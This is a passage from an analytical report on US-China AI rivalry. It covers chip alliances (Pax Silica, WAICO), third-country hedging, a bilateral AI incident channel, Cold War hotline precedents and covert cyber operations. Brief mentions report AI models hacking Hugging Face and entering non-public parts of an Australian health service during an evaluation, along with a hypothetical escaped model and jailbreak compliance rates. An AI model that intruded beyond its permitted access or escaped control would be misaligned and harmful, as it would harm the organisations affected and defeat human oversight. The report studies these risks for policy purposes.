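India, Indonesia and Brazil have hundreds of millions of users and many engineers. Their purchases help pay for research, and programmers who learn one country's tools tend to stay with them. Most other countries have little that either power needs, and their main worry is being shut out. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

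### How Washington recruits partners

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have sorted the world into tiers and capped chip purchases for most countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the tiers split the European Union's internal market. Trump's officials dropped the rule and have made separate deals with governments instead.

The main US-led grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy and chips that AI needs. Seven countries signed at the start. India joined in February 2026, a sign of better relations with the United States after a turbulent year, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*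 (2026). Gulf News' *Pax Silica* describes the main attraction as preferred access to advanced chips, leading models and chipmaking tools. The US International Development Finance Corporation and Export-Import Bank also offer financing for American AI infrastructure abroad.

On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The funding is less certain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had provided or officials had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, but the public listing gave total programme funding as $0.

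### How Beijing recruits partners

Chinese companies offer strong open-weight models, which other countries can adapt and run on their own machines. Huawei complements these models by offering governments packages of data centres, chips, software, training and maintenance. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* lists Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East among Huawei's markets. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but the company often already knows the national phone network and the relevant ministries.

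China also has its own grouping. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). They included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. Beijing presents WAICO to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

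Beijing's weakness is its chip supply, since Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how China could export its own older chips to poorer countries if its laboratories got more American chips through licences, smuggling or rental. Looser American controls on China might therefore help Huawei win customers elsewhere.

### Who uses whose technology

Nearly all advanced AI chips outside China are American designs, because Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia and sells most of it there. The market for models is more mixed. In Africa, Huawei supplies telecom and cloud companies with its own hardware running DeepSeek's open-weight models. DGA Group expects Chinese models to become the default for public services such as schools and clinics across much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

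Businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than leading closed ones, according to Anthropic, which sells closed models. However, many American companies have started to try Chinese models, usually on American cloud platforms. After OpenAI's models hacked the American company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself because the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, according to Roytburg. Most of this evidence covers sales and experiments, and much less of it covers how heavily people in each country use each model.

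### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE chose the United States for its most valuable purchase, advanced chips. Its leading AI company, G42, began removing Chinese hardware in 2023, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The US Commerce Department has since authorised G42 to buy large numbers of advanced chips, provided it meets security and reporting requirements. A framework between the two governments ties a planned AI cluster to monitoring and investment commitments, according to CSIS. The UAE joined Pax Silica soon after its launch (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). It also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to help prevent unauthorised transfers and misuse of technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

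China could not have matched the offer. DGA Group estimates that a one-gigawatt campus holds roughly a million AI chips, more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

The UAE still uses some Chinese technology. In 2025 G42 and a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from China's Alibaba. Emirati phone companies have also used Huawei equipment in their networks. The deal with Washington also gives the UAE some leverage. DGA Group expected major US developers to depend on at least one Gulf campus by the end of 2026, either for training or as a backup, which would expose them to instability in the region. In a US–China conflict, such a campus could become a target even if the UAE took no part.

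### Indonesia

Indonesia has divided its commitments. In February 2026 it signed a trade agreement with the United States that covers critical minerals, and in July it became a founding member of WAICO, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Like Malaysia and Thailand, it has not joined Pax Silica. The only Southeast Asian members are Singapore and the Philippines, both long-standing security allies of the United States, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026).

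Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* reports that most Southeast Asian governments see joining Pax Silica as a public bet on Washington that brings no enforceable economic terms, so they have preferred binding trade deals. This is *hedging*, keeping ties with both the United States and China to avoid depending on either.

Indonesian companies also earn money from the rivalry. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, a phone company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a Shanghai AI company to use remotely. That was legal at the time. Under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, a deal of that size would need a licence because it is several times the limit. Washington therefore has considerable control over this business, although Indonesia never joined its grouping. Indonesia can accept that more easily than the UAE could, because it isn't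 trying to host the world's largest training runs.

### Third countries in the scenarios

Most published scenarios give other countries a small role. In RAND's Cold War 2, the two powers lock them into rival systems. The four phases of CNAS's study depend only on which of the two powers has AGI, though the study advises Washington to avoid unnecessary constraints on other countries' choices.

OpenAI's exercise, *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, gives third countries more influence than it acknowledges. The company's Intelligence & Investigations team looked two years ahead and produced four futures by varying computing capacity and the adoption of AI.

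| | American AI leads in adoption | Chinese AI gains or leads in adoption |
|---|---|---|
| US compute grows fast | America's AI Century | China's AI+ World |
| US compute growth slows | The US Standard | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics |

The analysis starts from the claim that "only two countries in the world can build AI at scale", and other countries appear in it mainly as markets for the two to win. Their purchases still decide the outcome in two of its four scenarios. In The US Standard, American companies win customers through trust and alliances even though data centre construction in the United States has slowed. In China's AI+ World, the United States keeps building but loses ground because Chinese systems are cheaper and easier to customise. None of the four scenarios focuses on countries that buy from both powers and bargain over the terms.

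OpenAI has a commercial interest in this framing, which treats the adoption of American AI abroad as a measure of American leadership. It sells its services to governments, and *Ending the Capability Overhang* sets out ways for countries to become its partners. A blog that reprinted the scenarios with commentary from a Chinese perspective gave China's AI+ World a 40 per cent chance and America's AI Century 25 per cent, but did not explain how it reached either figure.

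In the 2028 scenario that Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and Chinese companies find customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. In its other scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common in poorer countries and give Beijing influence there. Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, have already joined China's organisation, so the first scenario would require some countries to reverse course. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, since it asks Washington to tighten controls on its Chinese competitors.

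### Two blocs or many hedgers

BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’* expects technology governance to settle into several blocs, with American-aligned and Chinese-centred systems side by side. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warns of parallel digital worlds if governments have to choose one camp. Membership so far gives this view only limited support. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU in June. Even counting every EU country as a member, more than 110 of the UN's 193 member states had joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO by August. But the countries that have joined include most of the world's largest economies and nearly every important chipmaking country.

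Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, signing up to the first on 25 June and the second three weeks later. This fits its older foreign policy, which the Belfer Center calls "double-hedging". Kazakhstan leans towards China to balance Russia, and towards the West, Turkey, the Gulf and others to balance both of them.

The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) cites an August Reuters report that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that Pax Silica could be incompatible with competing initiatives. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) quotes a US official as saying that partners "can't have it both ways". In early September, Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) still described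 Kazakhstan as belonging to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

The pressure would work best where Washington controls something that a country can't get elsewhere. If Washington made chip licences depend on staying out of WAICO, a country with plans like the UAE's would probably comply. A government that mainly wants a cheap model for its schools would have much less to lose. The most likely result for the next few years is therefore a split in advanced chips, with American conditions on most of those outside China, and a mixed market in models. A Taiwan crisis could force countries to choose, while large exports of Huawei chips would make hedging easier.

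### Verification and the spread of powerful models

Two tight blocs would simplify verification in one respect, because each power could police its own partners. American chip deals already require buyers to submit reports, and the November rule requires data centres to identify some of their users. But those reports go to the US government, and China would have little reason to trust an American account of what an Emirati data centre was doing. Each side might also suspect the other of hiding a project in a partner's territory.

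If most countries hedge, inspectors would need the consent of many more governments, some of which profit from selling to both sides. But a government that both powers trust could host the inspectors. DGA Group expects the international AI safety meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 to look for a permanent home in a neutral country such as Switzerland or Singapore, although Singapore was one of Pax Silica's first signatories.

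Neither grouping is designed to inspect AI projects. The AI Opportunity Statement commits its signatories to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). WAICO's founding agreement refers to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but this is a general aim, not a system of inspection.

Blocs would do even less to contain open-weight models, which people almost anywhere can download once a company publishes them. The best of them are only months behind the best closed models, so a dangerous ability that appears in an American laboratory could soon be available in an open model. Their safeguards are also weaker. According to Anthropic, the US government's testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round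 a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American models. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards.

Beijing may slow this spread itself. The Times of Central Asia reports that it is considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models. Hedging countries would then have to ask one of the two governments for access to the best systems, and that access can end overnight, as it did when Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June. A government that expects both powers to restrict access has a reason to download the strongest open model while it still can.

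## Limited guardrail agreements between Washington and Beijing

Since 2024, while also recruiting partners abroad, the two governments have held at least two rounds of official talks on the dangers of AI, made one matching statement about nuclear weapons and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. These steps do not limit what either country may build.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, between Chinese diplomats and officials from the White House and the State Department. The two sides published no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American technology restrictions. No second round followed before Joe Biden left office.

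Biden and Xi went further in Lima that November, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words, which makes it the firmest agreement the two countries have reached on AI. But it is only a sentence, and no office is responsible for carrying it out. Neither government has explained what human control requires, so an officer who launched because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles would still formally meet the commitment.

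Trump and Xi ordered further AI talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026, as CNAS reported. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit begins with a broader agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman has since called the AI talks an inherent part of building such a relationship, and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. If Beijing does treat the talks as part of the wider relationship, a serious quarrel about Taiwan or tariffs could end them too.

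### The September dialogue and incident channel

A few days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Roytburg, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The meeting was part of the regular trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

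The people who negotiate tariffs therefore run the AI talks as well. This is an advantage over the Geneva talks, since Bessent and He both have direct access to their leaders. The same few officials handle AI accidents, chip sales and rare earths, so either side could trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

The two leaders then approved a permanent dialogue and a channel for incidents. Each government published its own list of results. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one.

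| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "Established" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
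| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, so the two lists probably describe the same arrangement. But a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could later take the term in its usual, narrower sense and say that the model involved wasn't superintelligent.

The larger problem is that neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody outside the talks knew which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff it or what a government should do after receiving a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain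 Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes also mentions that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to notify Beijing if the service had been Chinese.

Neither government has reported using the channel. In a speech covered by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up, so it was probably not ready on 11 November.

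The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a Chinese naval drone malfunctioned near an American ship, that memorandum would probably matter more than the AI channel. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

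### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The agreement claimed after the November talks was the broadest and the least documented. The day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks, in which the wording shifts. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that a human should be involved before any major operation begins.

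The first version would rule out weapons that both navies would be reluctant to give up, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically because people react too slowly. The last version would hardly constrain anyone, because a commander could approve a war plan in the morning and leave the AI to choose targets all day.

China's account does not mention an agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but this is his own appeal and does not mention the military. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump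 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things before their officials put them in writing. So far, though, the evidence for the wider military commitment is an American television interview, whereas both governments' records include the nuclear commitment of 2024. A further meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

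It is also unclear whether the second exchange of the AI dialogue has taken place. If Yonhap is right that the November date referred to the Shenzhen summit, the leaders' conversation there may have counted as the second exchange.

### Why rivals can agree on narrow measures

Rivals can usually agree on measures that protect both of them without changing the balance of power. If an escaped American model damaged a Chinese power grid and Beijing mistook it for an attack, both countries would be worse off, whoever was ahead in AI. Warning Beijing would reduce that danger without reducing the American laboratory's lead. In Fearon's model, a warning wouldn't change either country's chance of winning a later war, so neither has a strategic reason to refuse an agreement to give such warnings.

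Such measures also need little inspection. Rivals have to check limits on computing power because a country gains by cheating on them, but a country that promises to report accidents or keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons mostly protects itself by keeping the promise. That incentive is not a perfect guarantee. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after its leaders had died, although it kept a few officers in the chain.

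Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on a channel for warning each other of AI accidents than to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model breaks into a Chinese network and there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing finds the intrusion and treats it as an attack, which would do the United States 50 units of harm. A prompt warning cuts the chance to 2 per cent, so it is worth 4 units (8 per cent of 50). But the warning would also embarrass a company and reveal to Beijing what the model can do. If Washington thinks that harm exceeds 4 units, it will stay silent. If Beijing is very unlikely to find the intrusion, a warning is worth almost nothing. The channel will therefore mostly carry news of accidents that the other side would have noticed anyway. These warnings are still useful, because such accidents are the most likely to cause a crisis.

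### Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a teleprinter hotline. President Johnson used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. He told Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

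The hotline did not change what either government wanted. President Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Brezhnev replied that the Afghans had asked for help, and the war continued. The hotline also did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had roughly 100 intercontinental missiles when the line opened and about 1,500 nine years later.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for the AI channel. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Washington and Beijing have not yet settled which AI incidents require a message. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, a government could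 mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other but did not limit the size of either fleet. Their ships had spent the 1960s harassing each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. The two navies reviewed incidents together every year. The arrangement survived the invasion of Afghanistan and the very bad relations of the early 1980s, probably in part because naval officers ran it and wanted to keep their crews safe. It did not end deliberate collisions. In 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute about the right of passage.

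AI incidents can be harder to notice than naval ones. When two destroyers collide, both crews know it, and the two sides can argue about the details at the annual review. When a model escapes a laboratory's control, the other country may see nothing, or only a strange intrusion with no obvious source. Trade negotiators, not engineers, run the AI dialogue, and their relations suffer first when the two countries quarrel. A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

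### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

Governments could avoid most of these problems with stronger, verifiable agreements. But Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse the necessary inspections, even when they would welcome the limit, because inspectors would learn secrets. Their explanation starts from how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy.

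Intercontinental missiles are easy to tell apart from civilian technology because hardly anything else looks like a missile silo, and satellites can count silos without anyone entering the country. Uranium enrichment is harder, since the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But a country has only a few enrichment plants, so inspectors can visit them and learn little about anything else. An agreement becomes very difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is also widespread, because inspectors would have to look closely at systems throughout the country and would learn too much about other things.

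Limits on AI are hard to verify. A data centre that designs medicines looks the same from outside as one that searches for security flaws in a rival's power grid, and sometimes one model does both. To find out what a data centre is doing, an inspector would need access to its software, its users' requests or the model itself. That access would also reveal trade secrets, military plans and weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

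The best way to verify an agreement between Washington and Beijing is for inspectors to count chips and measure electricity use, which is much easier than checking what an AI is doing or judging intentions. Plan A in *AI 2040* takes this approach, but smuggled chips and better algorithms would make these counts less reliable as a check.

Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested an order for these steps at the UN Security Council in September. Countries would begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and only then set up a worldwide alert system. Washington and Beijing have gone straight to the alert system, which was easier to agree on because it didn't need verification.

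### Steps towards limits or cover for a race

Supporters of small agreements hope that they will lead to larger ones, and the Cold War is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Two months after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The first limits on missiles followed nine years later. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and which of the other side's complaints are serious. The AI talks have also grown, from a Geneva meeting that produced no text to 2026 meetings that have produced a named dialogue and at least a plan for a channel. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has also put a more demanding subject on the American agenda, checks on advanced systems before their release, but China's summary doesn't list it.

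Sceptics see these agreements as a way to look responsible while racing. They can cite the same history. After the test ban, both superpowers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a worse precedent, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after joining. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons, which Amodei proposed as an easy first step, would be open to the same abuse.

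American officials have done little to hide their wish to keep competing on AI. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government using the talks to hide a race would probably not say such things in public.

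The charge of insincerity fits Beijing somewhat better. Xi's appeals for human control let China present itself as the responsible power, and China gives up nothing by making them while Washington refuses global rules. But Chinese leaders may also believe what they say, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell. A sacrifice by either government would be better evidence of sincerity, such as delaying a model because of something it learned in the talks, or using the channel to report an accident nobody else had noticed. Neither is publicly known to have happened.

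The evidence so far suggests that the agreements have neither led to limits on AI development nor prevented them. The two sides have added subjects to the agenda but have not accepted any obligation that would slow an AI laboratory. The Cold War examples suggest that this can change after a bad enough scare, and that earlier contacts then make negotiation quicker. They also show that such a change can take nearly a decade.

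### What guardrails change in AI development

The agreements have almost no effect on the pace of AI development. They don't require any laboratory to stop, wait or share its chips. The United States issued new rules on rented chips in the same week as the Shenzhen talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think those rules, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington politics will test the détente.

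A working channel for warning each other about AI accidents could also reduce secrecy somewhat. Washington can't warn Beijing promptly unless it hears about an accident quickly, so both governments would have a reason to make laboratories report incidents without delay. Companies would lose some of their freedom to choose when to disclose embarrassing failures. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation could start with nonsensitive technical information, though distrust may prevent even that. Methods for testing whether a model will ignore its instructions are a plausible example, because they would help a Chinese laboratory avoid a disaster without helping it much to catch up.

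The checks before release would matter most for safety, because a company that expects its foreign rivals to test their models properly has less reason to skip its own tests. Without inspections, it would have to trust that its rivals were doing so, and the effect would therefore be weak while the race is close.

The military understanding could have more influence on how armed forces use AI than on how laboratories build it. If generals take it seriously, they will ask for systems that explain their advice and wait for human approval. They will feel pressure to drop that requirement if they suspect the other side already has, because waiting for approval slows a force down.

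Diplomacy may also be too slow. The two governments took 28 months after Geneva to agree on a channel, and two months later it had no publicly known staff or rules. If automated research made AI progress ten times faster, laboratories would make 28 months of progress in less than three months.

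## Espionage, sabotage and other covert action below the level of war

In late August 2026, a month before Trump and Xi approved the AI incident channel, US authorities disrupted a Chinese-backed hacking operation that had spent years attacking key industries and federal agencies, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones 2026). A month after the summit, researchers reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, was still getting into American infrastructure networks, but the trade truce remained in place after both events.

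Covert action can evidently continue for years alongside summits. Whether covert conflict could be a lasting state of its own depends on what the intruders do. Theft takes information, positioning secures access that an attacker could later use to do damage, and sabotage does the damage. Publicly known cases include a great deal of theft and positioning but very little covert sabotage.

Most of that record comes from American companies and agencies, so it covers Chinese operations much better than American ones. Outsiders can do little to check Chinese claims about American operations, such as the Ministry of State Security's accusation in October 2025 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the centre that sets China's official time.

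### Stolen secrets and copied models

The hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine US telecoms companies in a campaign made public in 2024. It collected records of who had called whom, many of them from around Washington, and targeted the phones of Trump and JD Vance during that year's election. This was espionage, and nobody has reported damage to the networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned in 2022 that weak telecoms security had created a "perilous" situation. Congressional investigators have since found that three Chinese state-owned firms kept equipment or other footholds in American networks despite official crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of these firms' networks appeared in routes to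 Salt Typhoon's servers.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The model invented some of its findings, so the hackers still had to check its work. Even so, a campaign like this needs far fewer skilled people than it once did, which makes spying cheaper for any government with access to a good model.

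Employees also sometimes steal secrets from AI companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. No government has yet been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading model, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*.

A customer can distill a model without breaking in, by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, usually against the seller's terms of use. The fullest accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), where the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.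 The agencies say the companies disguised their requests by sending them through middlemen.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

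Both sides' cases have weaknesses. The ministry's argument that distillation is common doesn't address the charge that these companies evaded restrictions to do it. The American agencies say DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 first appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek has since updated its models, so the copying may be real even if the dates are wrong. The agencies also call distillation the core of the six companies' development. But neither they nor Anthropic, which separately blames seven Chinese laboratories, measured its importance to Chinese AI as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

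### Volt Typhoon's preparations

*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) traces Volt Typhoon's campaign to mid-2021, when the group began entering networks on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Its targets included water, energy and transport, which have limited value for ordinary espionage. In 2023, Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Analysts have since linked the campaign to a possible war over Taiwan.

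In early 2024, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon relied on. The group then made more use of another system, in which it assembles chains of hijacked devices and discards them after a few hours. It can build a new chain in less than two minutes, according to Kapko (2026) in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen, who found the system, have notified hundreds of victims. Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected, according to sources cited by DiMolfetta (2026) in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*.

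No public report describes any damage from these intrusions. Beijing would benefit from them in a war, or from American fear of what they could do in one.

### Stuxnet and the strikes on data centres

The Stuxnet worm, which journalists and former officials attribute to the United States and Israel, is still the clearest case of covert sabotage against a rival's strategic technology. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines around the end of 2009. Obama administration officials estimated that the worm delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Other experts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

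Nobody has publicly identified a similar operation against an AI data centre, but since March 2026 states have attacked data centres openly. On 1 March, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that this knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the Gulf, and that the attack is believed to be the first deliberate air strike on data centres.

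A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted it to find out how such centres supported enemy forces. But RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a strike nearby, and says it is very unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit did any military work. The strikes may have been meant to scare off investors, hurt American technology companies and make civilians feel the effects of the war.

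*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran and the United States have attacked at least five data centres between them, and that Iran hit the Bahrain site again on 21 July. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September.

An attack on Iran came closer to AI training. On 6 April an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, where staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian. A student who worked there said most of the equipment was gone (Hearst, 2026, *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*). The university blamed the United States and Israel and reported losing servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026).

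AI was probably not the main reason for the strike. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Sharif was already under Western sanctions over alleged links to military and nuclear work, as The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes. Iran reported attacks on about 30 universities, and the damaged buildings included laser and vaccine laboratories.

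### Why covert contests can last

The victims' responses differed according to what the attackers had done.

| Case | Kind of action | Victim's known response |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon | Theft | Sanctions on one Chinese company; new telecoms rules, later withdrawn |
| Campaign reported by Anthropic | Theft | Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the targets |
| Distillation | Disputed copying | Public accusation and advice to companies |
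| Volt Typhoon | Positioning | Public warnings; action against hijacked devices |
| Stuxnet | Covert sabotage | Cyberattacks on American banks |
| Iran's strikes on Amazon | Open attack in wartime | US attack on an Iranian data centre |

Of the six cases, only those with physical damage led to known retaliation in kind. Starting in 2011, hackers in Iran flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, and a leaked NSA document from 2013 described this as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. Goldman reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre after Iran struck Amazon facilities. This may be the site that CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes as belonging to a bank that paid Iranian soldiers. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and American cyberattacks on China could have gone unnoticed.

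Governments have reason to tolerate spying because they do it themselves and so can't easily treat it as an act of war. It is also cheap and hard to stop. The FBI's operation against the hacking group Volt Typhoon took investigators, court orders and months of work, whereas the group can replace a chain of devices in minutes.

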